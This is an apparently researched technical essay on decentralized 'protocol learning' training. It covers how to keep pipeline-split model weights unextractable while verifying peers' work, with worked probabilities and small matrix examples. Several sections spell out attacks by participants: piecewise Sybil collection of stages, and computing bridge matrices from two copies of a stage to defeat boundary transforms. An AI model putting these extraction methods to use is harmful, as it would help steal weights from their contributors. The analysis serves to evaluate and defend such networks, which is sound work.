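# Keeping model weights unextractable while verifying each stage's work in decentralized training

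## What is protocol learning, and why should no peer hold the whole model?

Protocol learning is a way to train a large neural network, and later run it for paying users, on machines that belong to many people and communicate over the ordinary internet. Each machine, or peer, holds one slice of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. The peers can train and run the model together, but none of them is supposed to end up with a full copy. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, has argued for the idea since 2024, and his company has built part of it.

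The training part works at moderate scale. Pluralis Research's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes a first public run that trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters (weights) on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer run that year, in which 330 contributor machines trained Pluralis-8B, a language model of 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) in 40 days. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data-center baseline, and the model's final error was close to that of a centrally trained reference.

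### How a pipeline divides a model

A model of this sort is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer, so an engineer can cut the stack between any two layers and put the pieces on different machines. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, did this for a prosaic reason: models had outgrown the memory of a single chip. The technique is pipeline parallelism, and each consecutive block of layers is a stage. With S stages, the whole computation is

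$$X_i = f_i(X_{i-1};\,\theta_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,S,$$

where $X_0$ is the input text in numerical form, $f_i$ is stage i, $\theta_i$ is that stage's weights, and the $X_i$ in between are the activations that each stage sends forward.

Training also sends information backward through the stages. The last stage compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and computes an error, called the loss. It then sends back an activation gradient, which records how the loss would change if each number it had received were slightly different. Each earlier stage uses the gradient it receives to work out how to adjust its own weights, without sharing the result, and to compute the activation gradient for the stage before it. Protocol learning depends on the fact that no stage needs another stage's weights to do this.

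An 80-layer model might be split into 20 stages of four layers each, with R = 10 replicas, meaning that ten peers hold each stage. The network then has 200 slots to fill, and each peer holds a twentieth of the model. A batch of text passes through one of the ten peers at each stage, from stage 1 to stage 20, and returns by the same route. The ten replicas of a stage process different batches at the same time, and if one drops out, the other nine carry on. Because they learn from different data, their weights would drift apart, so in Agora, Pluralis's training system, they average their weights at intervals.

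Sending one batch at a time would leave 19 of the 20 stages idle at any moment. Huang and colleagues therefore split each batch into M micro-batches that pass through the stages one after another, which cuts the idle share to about (S − 1)/(M + S − 1) for S stages. They also noted that only activations cross the boundaries between machines, so the links don't need to be especially fast. Home internet is still far too slow to carry the uncompressed signals between stages, so Agora compresses them roughly a hundredfold.

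The older way to divide up training is data parallelism, in which every machine has a complete copy of the model and trains it on a share of the data. This is simpler, but every participant ends up with all the weights.

### Why the weights have to stay inside

Pluralis's case for preventing that is economic, and it starts with how much hardware volunteers will lend. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) compares three pools of machines. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) in March 2020. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, on the order of 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about seventy times what Meta's chips would draw at full power. The Bitcoin figure is evidence that payment attracts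 machines, but it is weaker evidence about training, because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic and its hardware is mostly useless for neural networks.

So contributors need to be paid, but Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, rejects a fixed fee per operation. Somebody would have to raise the money before the run began, which brings back the dependence on large funders, and a peer on a fixed fee has no stake in whether the model turns out well. He proposes that contributors own the model in proportion to their work. During training, the network issues them credentials, which they can sell, and it answers queries only for someone who presents one. Each credential works once. The network then takes it back and issues a new one to the contributors, who can sell that too. The people who trained the model therefore earn income from it without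 needing a contract or a court.

The scheme fails if anyone can run the model elsewhere. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) lists what the owner of a private copy could do: compress it, use it in-house, or serve it from a data center at a lower price. The last is the most damaging, because a network running over home connections will usually have higher costs than a data center, which would undercut it with the network's own model. Credentials would then lose their value, and contributors who foresaw this would not have joined.

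*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) connects this to what economists call excludability, the degree to which a seller can deny a product to people who do not pay. The technical property meant to secure it is non-extractability, which means that no participant can assemble a working full set of weights for much less than the cost of training. This does not stop a customer from buying many answers and training an imitation on them, as customers of centralized AI companies can.

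### Measuring how well the protection works

Long and colleagues put a number on partial protection. Let $\hat{M}$ be the model that the network trained and $M'$ a model that an attacker obtains with the help of what it learned as a participant. The two count as equivalent if their performance differs by no more than a set tolerance, for instance half a point of perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text). Write $\mathcal{C}$ for the compute needed to obtain a model, including whatever the attacker spent on taking part. The excludability ratio is then

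$$\mathcal{E}_r = \frac{\mathcal{C}(M')}{\mathcal{C}(\hat{M})}.$$

If code and data are public and the attacker trains its own model from scratch, the ratio is 1. If it breaks into the network's systems and copies everything, the ratio is 0. If it joins honestly and gathers every stage, it pays for some weeks of participation, a tiny fraction of the cost of training, so the ratio is close to 0. If it gathers most of the stages and trains replacements for the missing ones, the ratio is α, the fraction of the original compute needed to train those replacements.

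In the *Great Convergence* essay and the paper on the No-Off Problem, Long required the ratio of extraction cost to training cost to be at least 1, so that extracting the weights would cost at least as much as training the model. Long and colleagues later judged that extraction is very likely out of reach for an individual or a coalition at any ratio above 0.1. Whether that holds depends heavily on the size of the model. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² operations to train. A tenth of that is around 1,800 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, which a small company can easily afford to rent. For a model that cost a hundred million dollars to train, a tenth is still ten million. A ratio of 0.1 therefore protects expensive models, but the models trained this way so far have been cheap.

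### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of these networks tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that a peer holds only one stage at a time. This follows from how pipeline parallelism works, and it was true of contributors to Pluralis-8B.

A peer could still collect all the stages over time, because nothing in the pipeline prevents it from leaving, returning under another name and receiving another stage. Long and colleagues propose using boundary transforms so that stages taken at different times no longer fit together. These transforms are random changes to the weights on either side of a stage boundary that cancel each other out.

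The strongest claim is that nobody, including the coordinator, holds the full set of weights. Pluralis-8B did not have this property, although Avraham and colleagues write in their abstract that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Outside contributors could join only the middle five of the model's seven stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last on its own cloud machines. Pluralis also ran machines in the middle stages, and these saved checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage, from which newcomers loaded their weights. Pluralis could therefore have assembled the whole model, whether or not it ever did. The arrangement gave some protection against everyone else, because a contributor who had passed through all five middle stages would still have had to train substitutes for the first and last.

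### Why sharding alone fails in a long run

Long and colleagues call the gradual collection of stages a piecewise Sybil attack. (A Sybil attack is one party posing as many.) Their calculation of its chances is short. Suppose that an attacker controls a share p of all the peers in the pool, and that at every time step the network fills its slots at random. The attacker misses any given slot with probability 1 − p. It misses all R replicas of a stage with probability $(1-p)^R$, and goes on missing them for T steps with probability $(1-p)^{RT}$. The chance that it has held the stage at least once is 1 minus that, and the chance that it has held all S stages is

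$$\left(1-(1-p)^{RT}\right)^S.$$

For the network of 20 stages and 10 replicas, and an attacker with 1% of the peers, the formula gives these values.

| Steps T | Chance of having held a given stage | Chance of having held all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 5 | 39% | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 87% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 88% |
| 100 | 99.996% | 99.9% |

The attack is very unlikely to succeed in the first few steps, but its chance of success passes one half at about 34 steps. A rougher estimate gives 36 steps, since the attacker fills about two of the 200 slots at each step, and someone who draws at random from 20 kinds of card needs about 72 draws on average to see them all. A smaller share of the network only delays the attacker. With 0.1% of the peers, the chance reaches one half at about 340 steps, and with 0.001%, at about 34,000. Long and colleagues expect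 T to reach millions or billions.

They also give an approximation, $(pRT)^S$, and use it to conclude that the attack succeeds once T is around 1/(pR). The approximation is accurate only when pRT is small. In the example, 1/(pR) is 10 steps, at which point the approximation gives a success probability of 1 and the full formula gives one in ten thousand. The real threshold for 20 stages is about 3.4 times later, but that delay is too short to help the defender.

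Splitting the model into more stages gives limited protection. With 100 stages and the same 1% share, the halfway point moves only from 34 steps to about 50. An attacker with a fixed number of machines takes longer because its share shrinks as the network grows, but with two machines it would still reach the halfway point in about 260 steps.

The assumption that the network reassigns every slot at each step favors the attacker, and Long and colleagues say that a real network would make switching harder. Agora, for example, admits newcomers slowly, and a central service chooses their stage. But even if a peer got only one new assignment a day, 34 steps would take 34 days, which is less than the 40 days Pluralis-8B trained for. Leaving and returning need not look unusual, since Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures in that run. The attacker also doesn't have to do much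 work, because a newcomer to Agora downloads its stage's weights while it is still waiting in the admission queue.

Training offers some defense because the weights keep changing. A stage copied in the first week fits poorly with one copied in the fifth, and stages copied at different times early in a run hardly fit together at all. This defense disappears once training ends, because the weights of a model in service stay fixed and an attacker can copy one stage this month and another the next.

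### The case for publishing the weights

Other open networks do not keep their weights secret. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 409* that the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained in a distributed way, and then began training a 32-billion-parameter model. Hivemind, a volunteer project, lets anyone take the trained weights. Slides from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describe Prime Intellect's approach as data parallel and Pluralis's as model parallel, and add that the two can be combined. Pluralis does not withhold the weights in every system. Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system for refining an already trained model, in which a central machine publishes a new 9-gigabyte version of the weights about every ten minutes for the workers to download.

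Publishing the weights lets anyone study the model and repeat any part of the work to check that it was done honestly. Long replies in the *Great Convergence* essay that giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars cannot last, and that an open training set-up matters more for understanding a model than its weights do. The first claim is a forecast about who will pay, and a release at 10 billion parameters does not refute it, since the costs he has in mind are far larger. The second is harder to accept. Long and colleagues concede much of this themselves, writing that hidden weights hinder safety evaluations and forensic analysis, and could help people who want to host harmful services without fear of a takedown.

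Long considers the No-Off Problem the most serious danger that protocol learning creates. Unlike a model in a data center, a model spread over thousands of independent peers has no single operator who can switch it off. It keeps running as long as enough peers stay online to cover every stage, and peers who earn money from it have a reason to stay. Verification makes this worse. If the network only spot-checks its peers and fines those it catches cheating, outsiders who think a run is dangerous could still wreck it by repeatedly joining, submitting bad gradients and paying the fines. Near-perfect checking would remove that emergency measure too. Long still expects protocol learning to lower the overall risk from advanced AI, because its data and methods are public and changes to the model need wide agreement. The problem currently applies more to what Pluralis wants to build than to what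 it has built, because Agora's admission service can refuse to renew a peer's access, and the model does not work without the first and last stages, which Pluralis runs.

But a network that pays its peers must check their work, since random numbers take far less computation to produce than honest gradients and might earn the same reward. Long and colleagues assume some form of work verification when they calculate the odds of extraction. The surest form is for an auditor to repeat a stage's computation, but the auditor then needs the stage's weights, which non-extractability requires keeping from spreading. How much protection do the weights lose when peers check each other this way, and can any design keep the model unextractable while catching the peers that cheat?

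## How are stages checked today, and who holds their weights?

To check a stage by re-execution, an auditor runs the stage's computation a second time and compares the result with what the peer sent. For one forward pass through stage i it needs the input $X_{i-1}$ that the peer received, the weights $\theta_i$ that the peer was using at that moment, and the output $\hat{X}_i$ that the peer claims to have computed. It also needs a tolerance ε, because two honest machines rarely agree to the last digit. The peer passes if

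$$\lVert f_i(X_{i-1};\,\theta_i)-\hat{X}_i\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Non-extractability mainly concerns the weights, but each of the other items causes its own difficulties. The Pluralis-8B run shows roughly how large they are.

### What an auditor has to obtain

A stage's input was easy to obtain in that run because peers did not send activations to each other directly. As Avraham and colleagues describe, machines called trainers, which held no weights, collected each stage's output, kept a copy for the backward pass and sent it on to the next stage. A machine other than the suspected peer therefore had a record of that peer's inputs and outputs. Storing the whole record would be expensive. Even after compression, each token takes about 51 numbers at every boundary. At four bytes per number, the run's 500 billion tokens come to roughly 100 terabytes per boundary for the forward direction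 alone. An auditor could instead keep one batch in a hundred, or about one terabyte per boundary, but this works only if peers can't tell in advance which batches it will keep.

The weights a peer used at a given step are harder to determine, even for an auditor with permission to see them. Pluralis-8B was trained for 60,000 optimizer steps over 40 days, about one a minute, and Pluralis saved a checkpoint of each stage every 500 steps, or about every eight hours. An auditor with only the checkpoint would often have to replay hours of training to reach the batch in question. It could ask the peer for its current weights instead, but a dishonest peer might supply doctored weights that produce the doctored output. To rule that out, peers would have to publish a short fingerprint of their weights at each step, before they know whether anyone will check that step.

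Rounding differences arise because graphics cards add long lists of numbers in different orders and round as they go. Contributors to Pluralis-8B used several types of card. Each worker also merged the batches waiting in its queue when it had memory to spare, which can change the order of the additions even on a single card. The tolerance ε has to cover all of these differences, which leaves room for cheating. For example, a peer could save time by computing in lower precision than it promised and still stay within ε.

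A correct forward pass is only part of a training peer's job. It must also send back correct activation gradients and adjust its own weights properly. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. If m and v stand for these averages and g for the gradient that the peer has accumulated during step t, the update is

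$$\left(\theta_i^{(t+1)},\,m^{(t+1)},\,v^{(t+1)}\right)=\text{AdamW}\left(\theta_i^{(t)},\,m^{(t)},\,v^{(t)},\,g^{(t)}\right).$$

An auditor therefore starts from three numbers per weight and must recompute g from every batch the peer processed in the step. In a middle stage of Pluralis-8B, about 15 workers shared 2,048 text sequences per step, so a typical worker processed around 140. Checking one output takes a single pass through the stage, while checking one update takes about 140 forward passes and 140 backward passes. Checking only outputs takes far less computation, but it misses a peer that answers every request correctly and then sends false weights when the replicas average theirs.

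### Existing holders and new ones

Whether an audit weakens non-extractability depends on who carries it out. If the auditor is already a replica of the stage, it has the weights, so the check doesn't copy them to a new machine. An outside auditor, an extra replica that the network adds to compare results, and each member of a committee that changes from check to check must all receive the weights first. They can promise to delete their copies afterwards, but nobody can enforce that on someone else's computer.

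For a stage with ten replicas, the number of parties that have held the weights grows as follows, if no committee member serves twice.

| Who repeats the work | After one check | After five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the ten replicas | 10 | 10 |
| One extra replica, which stays | 11 | 11 |
| The same outside auditor each time | 11 | 11 |
| A new committee of three each time | 13 | 25 |

The outside auditor looks harmless in the table only because the table covers a single stage. An auditor that checks each stage of a 20-stage network once receives, with permission, the weights of all 20. An attacker with 1% of the peers would need about 34 rounds of reassignment to have an even chance of collecting the same weights.

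Checks by existing replicas work less well than the table suggests, because the replicas of a stage drift apart until they average their weights. In Pluralis-8B they averaged only 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged only once every 400 steps. Avraham and colleagues had to send each batch's backward pass to the machine that had run its forward pass, because another replica would have computed a different gradient. Verification also has to allow for this drift. If a stage's output can move by at most $L$ per unit of change in its weights, then the outputs of two honest replicas with weights $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ can differ by up to $L\lVert\theta_i-\theta_i'\rVert$ on the same input, and the tolerance has to grow by that amount.

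Averaging at every step would not fully solve this on home connections. In Pluralis's first public run, Node0-7.5B, replicas were supposed to average their gradients at each step, but Pluralis Research found that some averaged with only 10% of their peers. It would be better for the audited peer to send its exact weights to the replica checking it. This reveals almost nothing, because the checker already holds a nearly identical version, but it takes time. Pluralis' *Startup sequence* reports about 900 million weights per stage for Pluralis-8B. At four bytes per weight, sending one stage takes nearly two and a half minutes at 200 megabits a second.

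The other difficulty is settling disagreements. If two replicas report different outputs, one of them is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. A network with ten replicas per stage can check against a third, but the example network in Pluralis' *Training Architecture* has only two workers per stage. It would have to give the stage's weights to a new holder, or find a referee who can settle the matter by repeating one small step of the computation. A larger R makes disputes easier to settle and makes it less likely that one owner controls both the suspect and the checker, but every added replica is another holder of the stage's weights.

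### Duplicating every stage

In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, an early proposal for checking pipelines, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) suggested that each peer check the one before it. The peer at stage i holds its own layers and a copy of the layers of stage i − 1. It receives the input and output of stage i − 1, runs the copied layers on the input, and continues only if the result matches the output it received. The researchers wanted to stop sabotage and paid little attention to who would end up with the weights. The privacy they discuss is that of the training data.

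A cheating stage could get around this by making up an input and computing the correct output for it. Lu and colleagues therefore had each stage also send its output to the stage two places ahead, so that the checker could compare the claimed input with what the earlier stage had sent. An alarm at stage i still left three suspects, stages i − 2, i − 1 and i, because the checker itself might be lying. Relaying all the signals through a trusted central server reduced the suspects to two. The server then bypassed both for that batch and left their weights unchanged, so the network did not have to restart the step.

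Lu and colleagues tested the scheme by fine-tuning (further training) existing language models of up to 7 billion parameters, each split across six types of graphics card. Their simulated attacker flipped the sign of a stage's output in half of all training iterations. When they trained Bloom-7B on abstracts of scientific papers, the attack raised the model's perplexity from 59 to 818 without the defense, but with the defense it was 28. The defense clearly prevented the collapse, but oddly, the defended model also did better than one that was never attacked. Lu and colleagues suspect that skipping layers reduced overfitting. They had turned off dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, because it disables random parts of a network during training, and the copied layers would no longer have matched the originals. Comparing the defended model with the unattacked one is therefore a poor measure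 of how much the defense harms quality.

This arrangement makes the weights easier to extract. With R replicas per stage, the weights of nearly every stage now sit on 2R peers, and a peer in a 20-stage network could collect the whole model in ten well-chosen assignments instead of twenty. Each peer also holds the stages on both sides of a boundary at the same time. The boundary transforms cancel out between those two stages, so they would not stop the peer from combining them.

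Duplication also takes a lot of computing power. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) object in *SENTINEL* that a network must devote half its resources to verification if it repeats all its work. When every pass runs twice on the same pool of machines, at most half of the passes can advance the training. The researchers instead place trusted verifier nodes between the stages to watch for unusual signals, which requires no stage's weights.

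Spot checks are the obvious compromise. Suppose a peer saves g by faking a task, the network checks a fraction q of tasks, and a peer that fails a check forfeits a deposit F. Cheating loses money on average when

$$qF>(1-q)\,g.$$

At q = 5%, a deposit of a little more than 19 times the saving is enough, and the network repeats only 5% of the work. If outsiders do the checking, fewer checks also mean fewer copies of the weights. But the calculation assumes that peers want to be paid, and a deposit won't deter a saboteur who doesn't care about losing it. Dolatabadi and colleagues also reject random sampling as a defense because some attacks can ruin a training run within a few iterations, perhaps before anyone checks.

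### Full copies, and IOTA's stages

Checking work doesn't conflict with protecting the weights in networks where every participant may have the whole model. Prime Intellect, which developed the checking method TOPLOC, and Nous Research, with its Psyche network, both use full copies of the weights.

Besides secrecy, these networks give up the ability to use small machines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with peers who did not have to trust each other. A full copy of that model takes 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, before counting the gradients and optimizer state that training needs. The smallest card that Pluralis-8B admitted had 24 gigabytes. Where every peer needs a full copy, someone with one such card can't take part or use it to audit the work.

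Macrocosmos, the company behind IOTA, splits its models by layers, as Pluralis does. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early training run that spread a 100-billion-parameter model over 16 stages on single graphics cards around the world, at roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. Each stage of such a model has around 6 billion weights, or 12.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. IOTA's validators check its peers. To re-execute a stage's work, a validator would need those 12.5 gigabytes, and a validator that did this for all 16 stages would have downloaded the entire model. It is unclear how the validators obtain the weights or whether they keep them, so IOTA is not yet evidence that a network can use outside auditors and keep its weights unextractable.

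### Who checked the work in Pluralis's public runs?

Pluralis has held three public runs, listed in its *What is Agora?* as Node0-7.5B (September 2025), Pluralis-8B (May 2026) and Pluralis-13B (September 2026). No one appears to have routinely re-executed contributors' work to check it in any of these runs.

Contributors to Node0-7.5B downloaded their stage's weights and optimizer state, about 2.4 gigabytes per layer, from a peer that already held them. Every newcomer therefore had everything an auditor would need except the batches. Pluralis Research had only a "weak form of verification" against peers that send random gradients, which checked that a peer was running unaltered code. Pluralis planned to add stage-level checks later.

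Pluralis-8B kept the code check but moved it to admission, where Agora's Authorizer service verified that each newcomer was running an unmodified build of the software. The admission log doesn't show how often this check caught a modified client, because it groups modified clients with outdated clients, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens. Together, these made up less than 0.5% of 3.3 million refusals.

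Checking the program is also weaker than checking the work, because the contributor owns the machine and can tamper with the program's memory while it runs. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator cannot look inside an admitted machine to confirm that it is doing its assigned work.

The run did have other safeguards. A monitor checked that each peer was serving the stage it had been given, and it accepted training reports only from trainers with a valid signature. Workers shut themselves down if their gradients contained invalid values, and Pluralis received an alert if gradients exploded. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the replicas' weights. These measures deal well with broken hardware and crude interference, but a peer that sends plausible false activations triggers none of them. A cheat can also remove the self-shutdown rule, because it runs on the contributor's own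 computer. Each worker kept its own count of the samples it had processed, and that count determined how much its weights influenced the average. A worker that overstated its count would therefore have gained influence over the whole stage, unless Pluralis compared the count with the number of samples the trainers had sent, which it could have done.

The run still ended close to its centralized reference, but this is weak evidence about security, since a run will also converge if nobody tries to damage it.

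Pluralis could have re-executed contributors' work in this run without giving the weights to anyone new, because it kept four machines of its own in each of the five middle stages, the only ones open to contributors. The extra computation would also have been modest. At one point early in the run, Pluralis's dashboard showed contributors supplying 8% of the network's computing power, a share that later rose. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the pool had a nominal capacity of about 39,700 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second), and Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages supplied about 500 each. If its machines in the middle stages were of the same kind, contributors supplied around 17,600, or 44% of the total. Repeating a twentieth of that would have taken about 880 teraFLOPS, less than two such machines provide. Drift between replicas would have complicated the comparison. For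 Pluralis-8B, at least, the conflict between verification and non-extractability had not yet arisen, because the company that would have done the checking already had access to all the weights.

The Pluralis-13B run made checking harder in one respect. It tested a new architecture without trainers, in which each peer sends its activations directly to a peer in the next stage. A central service, the Metadata Store, tracks who is taking part and how far each stage has progressed, but it holds no weights or batches. An auditor would therefore have to get a stage's input from one neighbor and its output from another, and either neighbor could lie unless peers sign the signals they exchange. The new architecture also lacks the machines to which Dolatabadi and colleagues had planned to attach their verifier nodes.

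It is unclear whether Pluralis-13B kept the code check. Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora describes defense against adversarial peers as future work that is "not yet implemented". The document is undated and still gives the averaging interval of Pluralis-8B, so it may predate the September run. But no account of that run mentions replacing the code check with a check of the work itself.

A newcomer to Agora still gets a link to a stored snapshot of its assigned stage, including the optimizer state. Pluralis now writes that no one contributor holds the complete model. This is more careful than the statement about Pluralis-8B that no single party possesses the full weights, because it applies only to contributors, not to the company that stores the snapshots.

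It is also unclear whether Pluralis has released the full weights from any of the three runs. Pluralis' *Quick start* tells contributors to create a Hugging Face access token so that Agora can "download the model weights" when it first runs. That could refer to a complete model, single stages or files the software needs for another purpose. If Pluralis has published a model's complete weights, non-extractability no longer matters for that model, and anyone with enough memory could at least evaluate it.

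The evidence on boundary transforms is better. Avraham and colleagues present unextractable models as an extension of what Agora does, and Long and colleagues cite the Node0 run as a deployment of activation compression. The published procedures for joining Pluralis-8B, training in it and averaging weights contain no step at which a worker would apply a transform. A newcomer started from a checkpoint that could be hours old, then took in the stage's current weights 5% at a time over the next 400 steps. If new transforms had taken effect during those steps, the newcomer's copy would have combined weights from different versions of the stage and would not have worked.

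So Pluralis-8B almost certainly ran without boundary transforms. Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-13B probably did too. Procedures differed between runs, but Pluralis's descriptions of the software for these two don't mention transforms either. Contributors to these runs received their stages in the form the network used, so two contributors who copied neighboring stages at about the same time could have joined the copies directly.

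## How do changing weight transforms keep a peer from assembling the model?

Boundary transforms are the core of the Unextractable Protocol Model, which Long and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The network applies new transforms at short intervals, so a copied stage works only with versions of the other stages from the same interval.

### The basic step with small matrices

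Suppose that stage i ends by multiplying its signal by a weight matrix V, and that stage i + 1 begins by multiplying what it receives by U. In a real model these matrices have thousands of rows and columns, but two of each are enough to show the method. Let the signal just before V be h = (1, 2), and let

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Stage i sends hV = (2, 3), and stage i + 1 turns it into hVU = (5, 6).

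Inserting an invertible matrix T and its inverse between the two stages changes nothing, because $TT^{-1}$ is the identity. The network can therefore fold T into the weights on one side and its inverse into the weights on the other, replacing V with VT and U with $T^{-1}U$. If the first transform T(1) is a quarter turn, the new weights are

$$T(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V(1)=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad U(1)=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

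Stage i now sends (−3, 2) instead of (2, 3), but stage i + 1 still computes (5, 6). Both machines then delete T(1), so only the change it made to their weights remains.

At the next transform step they fold in a second matrix, T(2), on top of the first. If T(2) swaps the two coordinates, the weights become

$$V(2)=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U(2)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

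The signal between the stages is now (2, −3), and the result is again (5, 6).

An attacker that copied stage i at the start and stage i + 1 after the second transform holds V and U(2). Its combined copy feeds (2, 3) into weights made for (2, −3) and outputs (−1, −6). In a full model, every later layer would receive the wrong input.

### The missing matrix

The attacker could repair the join by inserting a bridge matrix between its two copies. In the example this is

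$$B=T(1)\,T(2)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns (2, 3) into (2, −3). For copies taken at times t and t′, the bridge matrix is the product of every transform applied to that boundary in between, $T(t+1)\cdots T(t')$. Stage i generates each transform and sends it to stage i + 1, so an attacker that held stage i + 1 at time 2 has seen T(2). It was absent when the two stages exchanged T(1).

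The attacker cannot determine T(1) from the weights they hold. For any guess at T(1), some original U would have led to the same U(2), so the equations have infinitely many solutions. But if the two copies are only one step apart, the bridge matrix is a single transform, which the attacker has. Long and colleagues therefore make newcomers wait two transform steps before receiving a stage. With a transform every 30 seconds, that wait is one minute, and the researchers expect admission checks to take that long anyway.

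### Normalization and skip connections

The transform can cancel only if nothing nonlinear happens between V and U. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer first normalizes its input, which is a nonlinear step. This is commonly done with RMSNorm, which divides the signal by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. A transform that stretches the signal changes the size RMSNorm divides by. Even a pure rotation, which preserves that size, interferes with the learned factors, because each factor belongs to a particular coordinate and the rotation mixes the coordinates.

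Long and colleagues solve the second problem by moving the learned factors into the weight matrix that follows. For the first, they measure the size of XQ instead of the size of the signal X, where Q starts as a random orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a signal without changing its length, so at the start the two sizes are equal. When the incoming signal changes to XT, the stage replaces Q with $T^{-1}Q$, and the size comes out the same:

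$$\operatorname{norm}(XT\,T^{-1}Q)=\operatorname{norm}(XQ)=\operatorname{norm}(X).$$

Q must not start as the identity, because it would then equal the inverse of all the transforms so far, and anyone who held the stage could use it to undo them. If every transform is orthogonal, the network can drop the extra matrix. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) proves that RMSNorm with one factor for the whole signal gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it.

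Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. After a transform, the input arrives in the form set by the left boundary, while the output has to leave in the form set by the right one. The skip connection therefore needs a matrix of its own, updated at each step as

$$Q(t)=T_{i-1}(t)^{-1}\,Q(t-1)\,T_i(t).$$

The skip matrix depends on both of the stage's boundaries, which prevents an attacker from combining some of the stage's weights from one day with the rest from another. This gives transformers what Long and colleagues call full incompatibility. In a network without skip connections, some of a stage's weights would depend only on the left boundary and the rest only on the right, so an attacker could combine the first group from one day with the second from another. They call this partial incompatibility.

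### The odds of collecting a matching set

Under full incompatibility, in their analysis, an attacker has to bring all its copies to a single time. It can convert a copy by one step in either direction, so it needs every stage within three consecutive steps, and it then converts them all to the middle one. In three steps the network fills the R slots of a stage 3R times. By the same reasoning as for a network without transforms, an attacker gets a given stage in that time with probability $1-(1-p)^{3R}$, and all S stages with that probability raised to the power S. A run of T steps contains T − 2 windows of three steps. The chance of success in at least one of them is

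$$1-\left(1-\left(1-(1-p)^{3R}\right)^S\right)^{T-2}\approx (T-2)(3pR)^S.$$

The approximation replaces $1-(1-p)^{3R}$ with $3pR$ and then adds up the small chances for each window. The full formula treats overlapping windows as independent, which slightly overstates the attacker's chance.

For the network of 20 stages and ten replicas, with a transform every 30 seconds, the full formula gives the following.

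| Attacker's share of peers | Chance in one window | Time to an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 320,000 years |
| 2% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 years |
| 3% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 days |
| 5% | 0.8% | 44 minutes |

Without transforms, the attacker with a 1% share had an even chance of assembling the model after 34 steps. The improvement is very large, but it disappears quickly as the attacker's share grows. Long and colleagues advise keeping 3pR below about 0.2, but in this network even a 1% share gives 0.3. The times in the table are pessimistic in one respect, because the formula is for a network that reshuffles every peer at every step. In practice, the network would keep each peer in its assigned stage and admit the peers that had waited longest.

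More seriously, the formula is too optimistic because it assumes that an attacker can learn a bridge matrix only by being present for the transforms. An attacker that has held the same stage twice can calculate one. Once training has ended, the underlying weights are fixed, so two copies of a stage differ only by the transforms applied between them. In the example, a peer with V and V(2) can compute $V^{-1}V(2)$, which equals B. Transformer stages have matrices at both ends that allow this calculation. Only the left boundary's transforms change the first layer's query, key and value matrices, and only the right boundary's transforms change the last feed-forward matrix.

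Skip connections do not prevent this, because the attacker can leave B between two copies as an extra linear layer instead of folding it into the stage's weights. It can then repair each boundary separately, without converting the whole model to the transforms from one time. If it holds stages 1 and 2 together on Monday and stages 2 and 3 together on Thursday, it can use its two copies of stage 2 to find the matrix that joins Monday's pair to Thursday's stage 3. To assemble the model, it has to hold each pair of neighbors together only once, and the pairs can come from different times. It can recognize neighbors even if the network hides the stages' numbers, because both receive the same transform.

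The same reasoning gives the chance of this. With a 1% share, the attacker holds a given stage in 9.6% of steps and a given pair of neighboring stages in about 0.9%. After roughly 360 steps, it has an even chance of having held all 19 pairs. That takes three hours at 30 seconds a step, or about a year if the network reassigns peers only once a day. Long and colleagues analyze a close case, which they call partial incompatibility, and concede that the probability of extraction is still relatively high in practical settings. Keeping peers in their stages slows the attacker down, but it also lets a patient peer see every transform at both boundaries of its stage.

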